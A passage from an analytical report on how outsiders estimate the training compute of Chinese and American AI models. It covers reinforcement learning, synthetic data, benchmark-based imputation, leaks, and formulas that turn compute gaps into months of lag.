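Reinforcement learning adds operations that are hard to estimate because the model generates its own training data. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses two operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes another six, for a total of eight.

DeepSeek reported so little post-training for V3 that leaving it out of a compute estimate makes no difference. Assuming the same for K3 would be unsafe, because Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine teacher models, covering three fields at three levels of effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model practises tasks.

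The number of tokens per sandbox isn't public, but rough arithmetic can suggest how much compute may be missing from the estimate. If K3 generated and trained on 10,000 tokens in each sandbox, reinforcement learning took about 4e23 FLOP, less than pre-training it on one trillion tokens would take. At 100,000 tokens each, it took about 4e24 FLOP, more than all of V3's pre-training. Both figures would be somewhat lower because some sandboxes were used only for evaluation, but adding the compute used to run the nine teachers during the imitation stage would raise them.

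Later releases can add still more training compute. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by post-training K3 further. K3.1 Pro scores 3.5 points higher than K3 at the same size. The formula gives the same compute estimate for both models because neither the parameters nor the pre-training tokens changed.

Epoch AI has a separate column for fine-tuning compute but can't fill it in reliably when developers don't publish the amounts. Omitting this compute distorts a comparison between countries only if one side devotes a larger share of its compute to post-training. American developers publish too little about their post-training for outsiders to tell which way the comparison is distorted. The safest approach is to compare only pre-training compute and state that the comparison is limited to it.

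Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, raises a similar problem because the formula counts the operations for training on the text but not those for writing it. Huawei says it used synthetic data widely in a stage of Pangu Ultra's pre-training that covered 0.8 trillion tokens. If a model of the same size had written all those tokens, writing them would have taken 2.2e23 FLOP, about 2% of the compute for the main run. If Huawei had discarded nine drafts for each one it kept, the figure would be about 20%.

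Selecting data also takes compute. Huawei used a model to grade more than 10 trillion tokens for quality. A grader with one billion parameters would have needed 2e22 FLOP, which is negligible. A grader as large as Pangu Ultra would have needed a quarter as much compute as the main run. Developers have a strong reason to use small models for this, so the true figure is probably near the low end.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), likewise describes a large system for synthesising examples of a model using tools. K2's figure of 3.0e24 FLOP excludes the compute used to generate those examples.

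### 8-bit and 16-bit operations

Epoch AI does not adjust for the format of the numbers. It counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, even though the 8-bit one is less precise and chips can do it faster.

Counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much training a model received. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models before using it for V3. The training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training, so an 8-bit operation evidently contributed almost as much to training as a 16-bit one.

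An estimate of training compute is of limited help in working out how many chips a run needed, because a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can in theory train with twice as much compute on the same chips in the same time. Chinese training compute could therefore grow for a while without any increase in chip supply, and someone using the estimates to judge export controls might wrongly conclude that more chips were reaching China.

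DeepSeek doesn't seem to have got the full doubling with V3. Training ran at about 35% of the 16-bit peak, which would be ordinary for a run that used 16-bit numbers throughout. One likely reason is that V3's experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek says this communication takes about as long as the computation, so it designed a schedule to do both at once.

### Failed runs, experiments and the $5.6 million

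The formula counts each training token once, so it leaves out work that the developer had to repeat. DeepSeek reports that V3's training needed no rollbacks, or returns to an earlier state. V4's training was less stable and sometimes had to roll back. It then continued in a more cautious mode, which took about 20% longer while it was active. DeepSeek describes the total overhead as negligible. If it had been large, chip-hours would have been the better measure, because they include time spent on repeated work.

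Neither method counts the experiments that came before the final run, at least as developers usually report their chip-hours. For example, DeepSeek used two test models to check one design decision for V3, the use of 8-bit numbers in training. The larger was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on about a trillion tokens. That takes 1.3e23 FLOP, and the comparison required a second run with 16-bit numbers. Together, the two runs took about 8% as much compute as V3's entire pre-training.

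DeepSeek calculated V3's price of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $4 an hour, the same run would have cost about $11 million with no change in compute. The figure is also not an estimate of what the whole project cost, because it leaves out salaries as well as earlier research and experiments, which the company clearly said it had excluded.

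Many people know the number as the cost of R1, the model whose release rattled stock markets in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) correctly describes it as the estimated cost of training R1's base model, V3. The number therefore excludes the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train the French company Mistral's first Large model from the training cost and a cloud provider's prices, and it labels the result low-precision. This method is unnecessary for V3 because DeepSeek published the chip-hours and token count. Comparing V3's $5.576 million with an American company's whole research budget is even worse than converting it to compute, because the budget includes years of experiments as well as training runs, and the $5.576 million covers only one run.

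## Estimating compute when the developer discloses little

For most of the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and ByteDance, the developer has published neither a parameter count nor a token count, so outsiders can't apply the formula directly. They rely instead on, in roughly descending order of reliability, what the company has revealed, leaks, the chips it is known to have or, as a last resort, the model's benchmark scores. Many published figures combine two or more of these methods. The gaps and errors in these figures make China's lag look shorter, because benchmark scores tend to make Chinese training runs look larger than they were and the leading American models of 2026 mostly have no figure.

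### Partial disclosures and executives' remarks

xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, has one of the better-supported figures for a very large American run. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6e26 FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. For scale, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need about four and a half months for that many operations. Musk has an obvious reason to boast about his cluster, but outsiders can photograph a data centre from space, so a gross exaggeration would probably come out.

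Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset above 1e26 FLOP. The next largest on Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26. Without Grok-3, the top American figure on that list would be a third as large, and a lag calculated from the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be about eight months shorter.

Anthropic has disclosed less than xAI. Its comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimated 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. Anthropic hasn't commented on the cost of Opus 4, so Epoch AI reasoned from other Claude models. It estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP and that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model. Opus 4 is larger still, so Epoch AI concluded that it probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP.

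Some developers disclose only a ratio. Inflection, an American start-up, reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. That gives 8.4e24 FLOP if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right, and any error in that figure would make this estimate wrong by the same percentage. Epoch AI recorded 1.0e25 instead, because Inflection had reported that much for the previous version and the new one performed better. ByteDance claims that Doubao-1.5-pro performs like a dense model with seven times as many active parameters, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Doubao-1.5-pro Model with 50% Gross Margin*. That ratio can't be used to estimate compute without the size of either model.

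Epoch AI does give a figure for ByteDance's earlier Doubao-pro, 2.5e25 FLOP, and grades it high-precision. The stated basis is "parameter count and dataset size", but Epoch AI's list gives neither number and names no source for them, referring readers to the model's database entry instead. Under the formula, 2.5e25 FLOP implies that active parameters times tokens equals about 4.2e24. That means 417 billion active parameters if ByteDance used 10 trillion tokens, or 278 billion if it used 15 trillion. Either would be at least twice as many as Huawei's Pangu Ultra has.

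ByteDance may have trained a dense model that big. But Doubao-1.5-pro is a mixture-of-experts model, and if Doubao-pro is one too and the record lists its total parameters, the compute figure is several times too high. Anyone who relies on the 2.5e25 figure should check this first, because its high-precision grade depends on both inputs being accurate.

Executives also talk about their rivals, though with less authority. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, report on a December talk by Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's AI research division, Seed. Zhu passed on an industry guess that leading American labs pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. That would be about six times DeepSeek's token count for V4-Pro. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 200 trillion tokens would take 1.2e26 FLOP, but the active parameter counts of these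 labs' models are as uncertain as the token counts.

Zhu's figures also suggest that the formula could miss a large amount of compute. According to *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026), producing 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens might mean generating about 1,000 trillion. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, so if a model of the same size generated the data, this would take about 1.7 times as much compute as the whole 200-trillion-token training run.

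### Leaks and press reports

The most influential estimate from leaks puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI based it on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that length as 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, 2.1e25 FLOP is 2.6e18 operations a second. If the chips were A100s, the run would have taken 27,000 of them at 30% utilisation or 16,000 at 50%.

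If the reports are accurate, the estimate is fairly precise. The difference between 90 and 100 days changes it by about 10%, and the uncertainty about utilisation is less than a factor of two. The bigger risk is that the reports are wrong, which the calculation can't detect. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative record, the lowest of its three confidence grades, which allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction. If GPT-4's true training compute were 31 times the estimate, it would exceed Grok 4's, which is hard to believe of a model from March 2023, so the grade is better read as a warning about the evidence than as a literal error range.

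An error in GPT-4's compute estimate could affect other records. Epoch AI supports its figure for Claude 3 Opus partly by noting that the model's compute was similar to GPT-4's, and the 1.0e25 FLOP recorded for Inflection-2.5 would be too low if GPT-4 used more than 2.5e25. V4-Pro's lag, when measured backwards, also starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023. If GPT-4's true compute was less than half the recorded figure, the lag would instead start when the next American model passed 9.7e24 FLOP, and it would be shorter.

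Leaks about money are harder to use than leaks about chips. For example, *Report on Frontier Model Training* cites leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, and estimates that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 250 million chip-hours, enough for 1.1e26 FLOP on A100s at 40% utilisation, or five times Epoch AI's figure. The obvious explanation is that a year's budget also pays for experiments, data and other models. Leaked spending is therefore useful as a ceiling on the size of a run, but is a poor estimate of it.

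### Inference from a developer's chips

Two methods of estimating GPT-4.5's training compute give very different results. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 40% utilisation, those ranges give 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives only 6.4e25 for GPT-4.5, a figure imputed from benchmark scores. Even the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30% utilisation would give 9.2e25. The hardware evidence is better, and it suggests that the listed figure is too low.

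Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*, but the press has not said how long they ran. If they were H800s running at 40% utilisation, they would need about a month to do 2.1e25 operations, the amount K3 would need if it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro. If they were A100s, they would need more than three months. Both durations are plausible, so the chip count does little to narrow the estimate. It does rule out a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take the H800s about two years.

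It is reasonable to assume that most large Chinese training runs use Nvidia chips. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, examined the skills that six Chinese developers were hiring for. Their best guess is that these companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. The postings contain no quantities. Exceptions include Huawei's own models and ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS, which ByteDance pre-trained on Chinese chips in 2025, as 邓 and 张 report.

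Chip holdings also affect which models Epoch AI places above 1e25 FLOP when it has no other figure for training compute. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 1e25. It put OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 above the threshold because they outperformed Movie Gen and their developers have more compute. It left the Chinese generators Kling and Seedance among the models it can't rule out, although they also perform well. This is a sensible guess, but it assumes that Chinese companies have fewer chips, so using these records to show that a chip shortage holds back Chinese training would be circular.

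### Imputation from benchmark scores

If nothing else is available, an analyst can estimate a model's compute from its test results, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI starts with models whose compute and scores are both known, and fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for each benchmark. In its simplest form, the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. For a model with unknown compute, the analyst solves for x:

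x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k

This gives one compute estimate per benchmark. Epoch AI takes the median, so a single odd result, such as a score on a benchmark the developer specifically trained for, has little influence.

Suppose m is 24 and k is 1.5. The estimated training compute is then 8.4e24 FLOP for a model that scores 80%, 2.9e25 for one that scores 90%, and 9.2e25 for one that scores 95%. Going from 90% to 95% triples the estimate, whereas going from 50% to 55% raises it by only about a third. The method therefore works badly on benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved, because a few lucky answers can change the estimate a lot.

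Developers learn to get better performance from the same amount of compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute used to train new ones. To estimate compute for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute, refitting the curves without them and comparing the resulting estimates with the true figures. The table shows the published results, with the ratio added. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

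| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family) | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family) | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (family) | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

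The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that uses no information about how the model was trained. But the rows come from only three developers, and one model appears twice. None of the true figures is above 3.8e25 FLOP, so the test gives no evidence about accuracy at the scale of GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

The method overestimated the training compute of all three Chinese models, typically by a factor of about two, while its errors for Meta's models went both ways and nearly cancelled out. This could be chance, since all three estimates would be too high one time in eight if errors were equally likely in either direction. But there is good reason to expect the pattern, because the method assumes that a new model performs as well for its compute as the reference models did, and so overestimates the compute of more efficient models.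 DeepSeek-V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model, had the largest error in the table.

If compute grows fivefold a year, doubling a Chinese model's estimated compute shortens the lag calculated from the ratio by about five months. An error as large as the one for DeepSeek-V2 shortens it by 11 months.

Among Chinese models, this matters most for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, which has the highest Chinese figure on the list at 3.6e25 FLOP. Epoch AI imputed that figure from benchmark scores and grades it low-precision. If it is too high by the same factor as the estimate for Qwen-2.5, the true figure is 1.9e25. If the factor is the same as for DeepSeek-V2, the true figure is 7.8e24, which is below 1e25. Z.ai's later GLM-4.5 is listed at 4.4e24, about an eighth as much as GLM-4-Plus. A company can switch to a design that needs less compute, but such a large drop is another reason to doubt the earlier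 figure. Dropping GLM-4-Plus and using Doubao-pro as the largest Chinese run adds nearly three months to the lag.

Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases from ByteDance and several large American companies, but it found other Chinese candidates mainly through leaderboards. This adds to the problem because a Chinese model with mediocre scores could be missed even if it used more compute than an efficient, high-scoring one that made the list.

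Distillation affects imputed compute even more than efficiency does, because a student model's scores partly reflect the compute that went into its teacher. Zhu said that a few trillion tokens of distilled data can raise a model's abilities quickly. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, training on three trillion extra tokens would take about 7e23 FLOP, or a fifth of its pre-training compute, but the imputed compute could rise by much more. Companies with little compute have the most to gain from distillation. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). ByteDance says it has decided against distillation. If so, imputation would inflate its models' compute less than that of a rival that distils, and a single correction factor for all Chinese models wouldn't work.

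### A capability lag under another name

If an analyst imputes both the American and the Chinese figure, the compute gap is just the gap in scores on a different scale. On one benchmark, m cancels out, and the difference in x is

(ln(score / (1 − score)) for the American model − the same for the Chinese model) / k

This estimate uses no information about chips, tokens or parameters, except through the reference models used to set k. Dividing the result by the growth rate of compute gives a capability lag in months, which isn't independent evidence of a compute lag. If only the Chinese figure is imputed, the comparison mixes the two kinds of lag.

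In its documentation, Epoch AI tells users to exclude imputed compute figures from any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute, because those figures were estimated from the scores. Users can filter them out using the database's field for estimation method. Anyone comparing China's compute lag with its capability lag to see which is longer should also exclude them.

Epoch AI's own China study of January 2025 used imputed figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't break the rule, because the study related compute to release dates, not scores. Epoch AI also reported that including them didn't noticeably change the main results. This is reassuring for a trend fitted to 109 models, but less so for a comparison of the single largest model on each side, where one imputed figure can determine the result.

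Epoch AI does not impute training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They use more compute when answering, so their scores relate differently to training compute. They are also trained differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most earlier language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, and that the new post-training methods allow roughly ten times less pre-training for the same performance. A curve fitted to the older models could therefore overestimate a reasoning model's training compute about tenfold, which is equivalent to 17 months of lag.

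Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, and progress in algorithms would have made its compute look too high. Imputation therefore suits ordinary language models from around 2024 but offers little help with the leading models of 2026.

### The missing American figures

American developers are at least as secretive as Chinese ones. The table shows Epoch AI's information on the main 2025 models of four companies, from its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP and its estimate for Grok 4.

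| Developer | 2025 models with a figure (FLOP) | Placed above 1e25 without a figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (6.4e25) | GPT-4.1, o3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4e25), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0e25), Claude Opus 4 (1.5e26) | none |
| Google | none | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI | Grok-3 (4.6e26), Grok 4 (5e26) | none |

Coverage is worse for 2026, because Epoch AI's capability table has no compute figures for that year's flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since early 2025, the American reference line has consisted almost entirely of two xAI models.

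The 2025 models without compute figures may not have used more compute than the largest known models. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. It also noted that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The models with the best benchmark scores were often not the ones with the most training compute, so a famous model with no published figure didn't necessarily use an unusually large amount.

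This assumption is much less safe for 2026. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, and by then the data centres for larger runs existed. Lee calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time GPT-4 took to train. One run using all that capacity over the same period would use about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. Company accounts give an even looser limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 7e27 FLOP, but the money also has to pay for experiments and serving customers.

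An analyst who needs an American figure for July 2026 can keep using Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP from a year earlier, or assume that the frontier kept growing fivefold a year and use 2.5e27. The higher figure makes the estimated lag 12 months longer. The analyst should report both results, since the lower figure is almost certainly too low and the higher one assumes growth that no individual record confirms. For Chinese models near 1e25 FLOP, most of this uncertainty can be avoided by measuring the lag back to when an American model first used as much compute, but this will stop helping once a Chinese training run passes Grok 4.

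### ByteDance's 10-trillion-parameter model

In August 2026 two leaks suggested that ByteDance might be preparing such a run. On 6 August, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, which it might never release. The next day the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to a summary by 凤凰网科技, *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, who described early pre-training that would normally last three to six months and said the exact size would be settled later.

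Other outlets repeated the story, which made it look better confirmed than it was. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) kept the wording "as many as 10 trillion", but The Next Web changed it to "around 10 trillion". The headline of 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) gives one billion parameters, ten thousand times too few, though the article has the right number and adds that ByteDance had not responded. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) still used the lower figure of 5 trillion. The comparison with Anthropic's Mythos 5 is also weak, because the 8 trillion parameters usually given for that model are an industry guess.

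The 10 trillion figure, even if correct, is a total parameter count. The formula needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and neither leaked. Other Chinese models offer a rough guide to the share of parameters that are active. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters for each token, or about 4%. The share is about 3% for V4-Pro and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

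At the low end, training a 5-trillion-parameter model with V4-Pro's share of active parameters on Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would take 1.4e25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 took. At the high end, training a 10-trillion-parameter model with V3's share of active parameters on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take 1.1e26 FLOP. The difference corresponds to about 15 months of lag. If ByteDance matched the 200 trillion tokens that Zhu attributed to American labs, the high estimate would rise to 6.6e26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 took.

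Zhu confirmed in December that Seed's next model would be significantly larger, but gave no numbers. If the reported schedule was right, pre-training would end between November 2026 and February 2027, and fine-tuning would follow. Until the token count and the number of active parameters are known, databases should list the model without a compute figure, and a lag calculated for 2026 should exclude it.

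## Turning compute estimates into months behind

Analysts turn compute estimates into months in four main ways. A backward lag is how long ago the leader first used as much compute as the follower uses now. A forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Threshold crossing compares the dates on which each side first passed a fixed amount of compute. The crudest method is to pick one model from each side and compare their release dates. The choice of method can change the result considerably. On one pair of trend lines from January 2025, China's backward lag is 16 months and its forward lag is 24 months.

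### The conversion formula

If compute grows at a steady rate, the same formula gives the backward and the forward lag:

months = 12 × ln(compute gap) / ln(annual growth factor)

The compute gap is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The annual growth factor is the number compute is multiplied by each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The backward lag uses the leader's growth factor, and the forward lag uses the follower's.

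If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, then m months ago it was smaller than today's by a factor of g^(m/12). The backward lag is the value of m at which this factor equals the compute gap, and taking logarithms gives the formula. The forward lag is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level, so the follower's growth factor replaces g.

Suppose the leader's training compute is ten times the follower's and grows fivefold a year, while the follower's grows threefold. The backward lag is then 17 months and the forward lag is 25. The forward lag is longer whenever the follower grows more slowly than the leader, and the two lags are equal when both grow at the same rate.

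According to scaling01, people who talk about a gap in months usually mean the backward lag, because a forward lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about future compute and talent. But the forward lag is more useful for thinking about a pause, because it is how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped scaling up altogether.

An analyst also has to state the date from which a lag is counted. Using test scores rather than compute, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 7 March 2027 and called this a forward gap of 11 months, counting from Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026. From mid-July, when the release of Kimi K3 prompted the analysis, the projected wait was under eight months. The 11-month figure is a predicted threshold-crossing lag, with Mythos Preview's score as the threshold.

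### Epoch AI's January 2025 study

The best-documented estimate of China's compute lag comes from an Epoch AI study that used a snapshot of its database from 7 January 2025. The snapshot held 2,361 models. Epoch removed those without a publication date or a compute figure, which left 485 Chinese and 1,748 non-Chinese models, or 2,233 in total. Malik found compute figures for only 1,379 models over a year later, so some of the 2,233 may still have lacked them. This shouldn't affect the result, because models without compute figures can't be ranked by compute.

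Epoch AI then removed separately fine-tuned models, took the running top ten for each group and kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left the 49 Chinese and 60 non-Chinese models. The data included the 11 compute figures Epoch AI had imputed from benchmark scores.

Epoch AI ranked all types of model together before selecting the language models. Before 2020, language models were smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds, so most of the early ones never made the top ten. Ranking language models separately would have included them, and the early part of the trend would probably have been steeper because language models were still catching up with the other systems.

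The next step was a log-linear regression for each group, which fits straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time. On such a chart, steady growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a larger growth factor. Epoch AI considered three shapes:

- one straight line for the whole period
- a line that bends at a single date, called a breakpoint
- a line that jumps at the breakpoint and continues with a new slope

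The analysis tested a breakpoint in every month with at least ten models on each side and excluded downward jumps as implausible for the largest training runs.

A line with a breakpoint nearly always fits the data better than one without, even if the bend is only noise. Epoch AI therefore chose among the candidates using the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters in the fitted line, n is the number of models, and L measures how probable the data are if the line is right. A lower score is better. With 49 Chinese models, each extra parameter adds 3.9 points, so a bend is worth including only if the better fit lowers the score by more than the extra parameters raise it.

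When two shapes had BIC scores within 2 points of each other, Epoch AI compared them by fitting each to nine tenths of the data, measuring the error on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. If the average errors were within 5% of each other, it chose the shape with fewer parameters.

To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI ran 1,000 bootstraps. For each one, it drew a new random sample from the original models, with some repeated and others left out, and fitted the lines again. Because it also repeated the search for breakpoints each time, its intervals include uncertainty about when the Chinese trend changes slope.

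In the preferred fit, the growth rate of Chinese training compute changes in October 2021, without a jump in level, and is 2.9 times a year from then on. Non-Chinese training compute grows 4.8 times a year throughout. Epoch AI found that if the Chinese trend continued, it would take about two years to reach the non-Chinese trend's January 2025 level. American chip controls can't explain the 2021 change, because they began a year later.

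The two growth rates cover different periods. The 4.8 figure is an average over all the non-Chinese data since 2018, while the 2.9 figure describes only the years after October 2021. The longer average would hide any change in growth outside China during those later years.

### What the two-year figure leaves out

Epoch AI's two years is a forward lag, although it is easy to read as a statement that China was two years behind. The backward lag was shorter. Growing 2.9 times a year for two years multiplies compute by 2.9 × 2.9, or about 8.4, so that must have been the compute gap between the trend lines. At 4.8 times a year, the non-Chinese line had taken only about 16 months to grow that much:

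12 × ln(8.4) / ln(4.8) = 16.3 months

China was therefore at the level the rest of the world had reached around September 2023. The figure is approximate because "about two years" is rounded. A forward lag of 21 to 27 months would fit that description, and the backward lag would then be between 14 and 18 months.

At these growth rates, China would never catch up with the leader, so two years is also not the time it would need to do so. By the time China reached the target, the leader's training compute would have grown 23-fold if it kept up its pace.

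Epoch AI also published growth rates from several alternative fits. For the Chinese models, the line with the lowest BIC jumps in April 2021 and then grows 3.5 times a year. The tie-breaker ruled it out, but if it is right, China needed about 1.5 years rather than two. For the non-Chinese models, the line with the lowest BIC bends in December 2019 and then grows 4.3 times a year. Using only the largest model to date in each group, instead of the top ten, gives growth since late 2021 of 3.1 times a year in China and 4.2 elsewhere.

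The table converts these rates into lags. The forward lags in the first two rows are Epoch AI's, and the rest come from the formula. The published results don't include a gap for the fits in the third and fourth rows, so the third row uses the second row's gap as an assumption, and the fourth uses the first row's.

| Fit | Growth in China | Growth elsewhere | Compute gap | Forward lag (months) | Backward lag (months) | Change in backward lag (months a year) |
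|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred lines | 2.9 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 24 | 16 | +3.9 |
| Lowest BIC for China only | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 18 | 14 | +2.4 |
| Lowest BIC for both groups | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 18 | 15 | +1.7 |
| Largest model only | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 23 | 18 | +2.5 |

Switching from the preferred Chinese line to the steeper one cuts the forward lag by six months but the backward lag by only two. A steeper Chinese line ends closer to the other line, which shortens both lags, but it also makes the projected catch-up faster, which shortens the forward lag further. Therefore, 14 to 18 months is a more robust estimate of China's lag in January 2025 than two years.

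The lag also grows in all four fits. This matters more than the exact number of months, since a single outlying model could shift either line by a month or two.

The forward lag remains the right figure for questions about an American slowdown, such as the one tilmanr and Schaeffer raise. The trend lines give a rough answer for compute. If everyone outside China had stopped scaling in January 2025, China would have drawn level in two years. If they had merely slowed down, the calculation has to subtract the leader's remaining growth:

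months to catch up = 12 × ln(compute gap) / (ln(follower's growth) − ln(leader's growth))

If growth in the leader's training compute had slowed from 4.8 times a year to 2, China would have needed 69 months to catch up. If it had slowed only to 3 times a year, the leader would have stayed ahead for good, because China's compute was growing 2.9 times a year. Both results assume that China's growth rate wouldn't change. It might fall if the Americans used the time to stop chip smuggling, or rise if the Chinese government saw an opportunity and paid for larger training runs.

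### Extending the trend to the end of 2026

When both sides grow steadily, the backward lag changes by the same number of months each year:

change per year = 12 × (1 − ln(follower's growth) / ln(leader's growth))

If training compute grows 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year at the frontier, the backward lag (the time since the frontier was at China's current level) grows by 3.9 months a year. It would rise from 16 months in January 2025 to about 24 months by the end of 2026. Over the same period, the compute gap would grow from 8.4-fold to 23-fold, and the forward lag (the time China would need to reach the frontier's current level) would grow from 24 months to 35.

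The forward lag for January 2025 and the extrapolated backward lag are both 24 months because they measure the same interval. If China takes two years to reach the leader's January 2025 level, then when it gets there, it will be using as much compute as the leader did two years earlier. The forward lag on any date equals the backward lag on the day the follower reaches the leader's level from that date.

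So the 24-month figure doesn't depend on what American developers did after January 2025. China would reach their January 2025 level at the end of 2026 as long as its own compute grew 2.9-fold a year. This helps because few of the leading American models since then have compute figures. The compute gap does depend on American growth, and would be 25-fold rather than 23-fold at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI reports.

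The extrapolation's weakest assumption is the growth rate of Chinese compute. If Chinese compute only doubled each year after January 2025, the backward lag at the end of 2026 would be about 30 months. The alternative fits, which have faster Chinese growth, give 19 to 23 months.

Actual models provide a rough check on the extrapolation. On Epoch AI's list of runs above 1e25 FLOP, the ten largest models with a compute figure that were released outside China by January 2025 range from 1.6e25 to 5.0e25 FLOP. If the lag is 24 months, the newest large Chinese models should be in or near that range by the end of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7e24, is below it. Kimi K3 could be inside or below it, depending on its undisclosed token count. These results are compatible with a 24-month lag, but they fit a somewhat longer one at least as well.

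### Comparing single models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4

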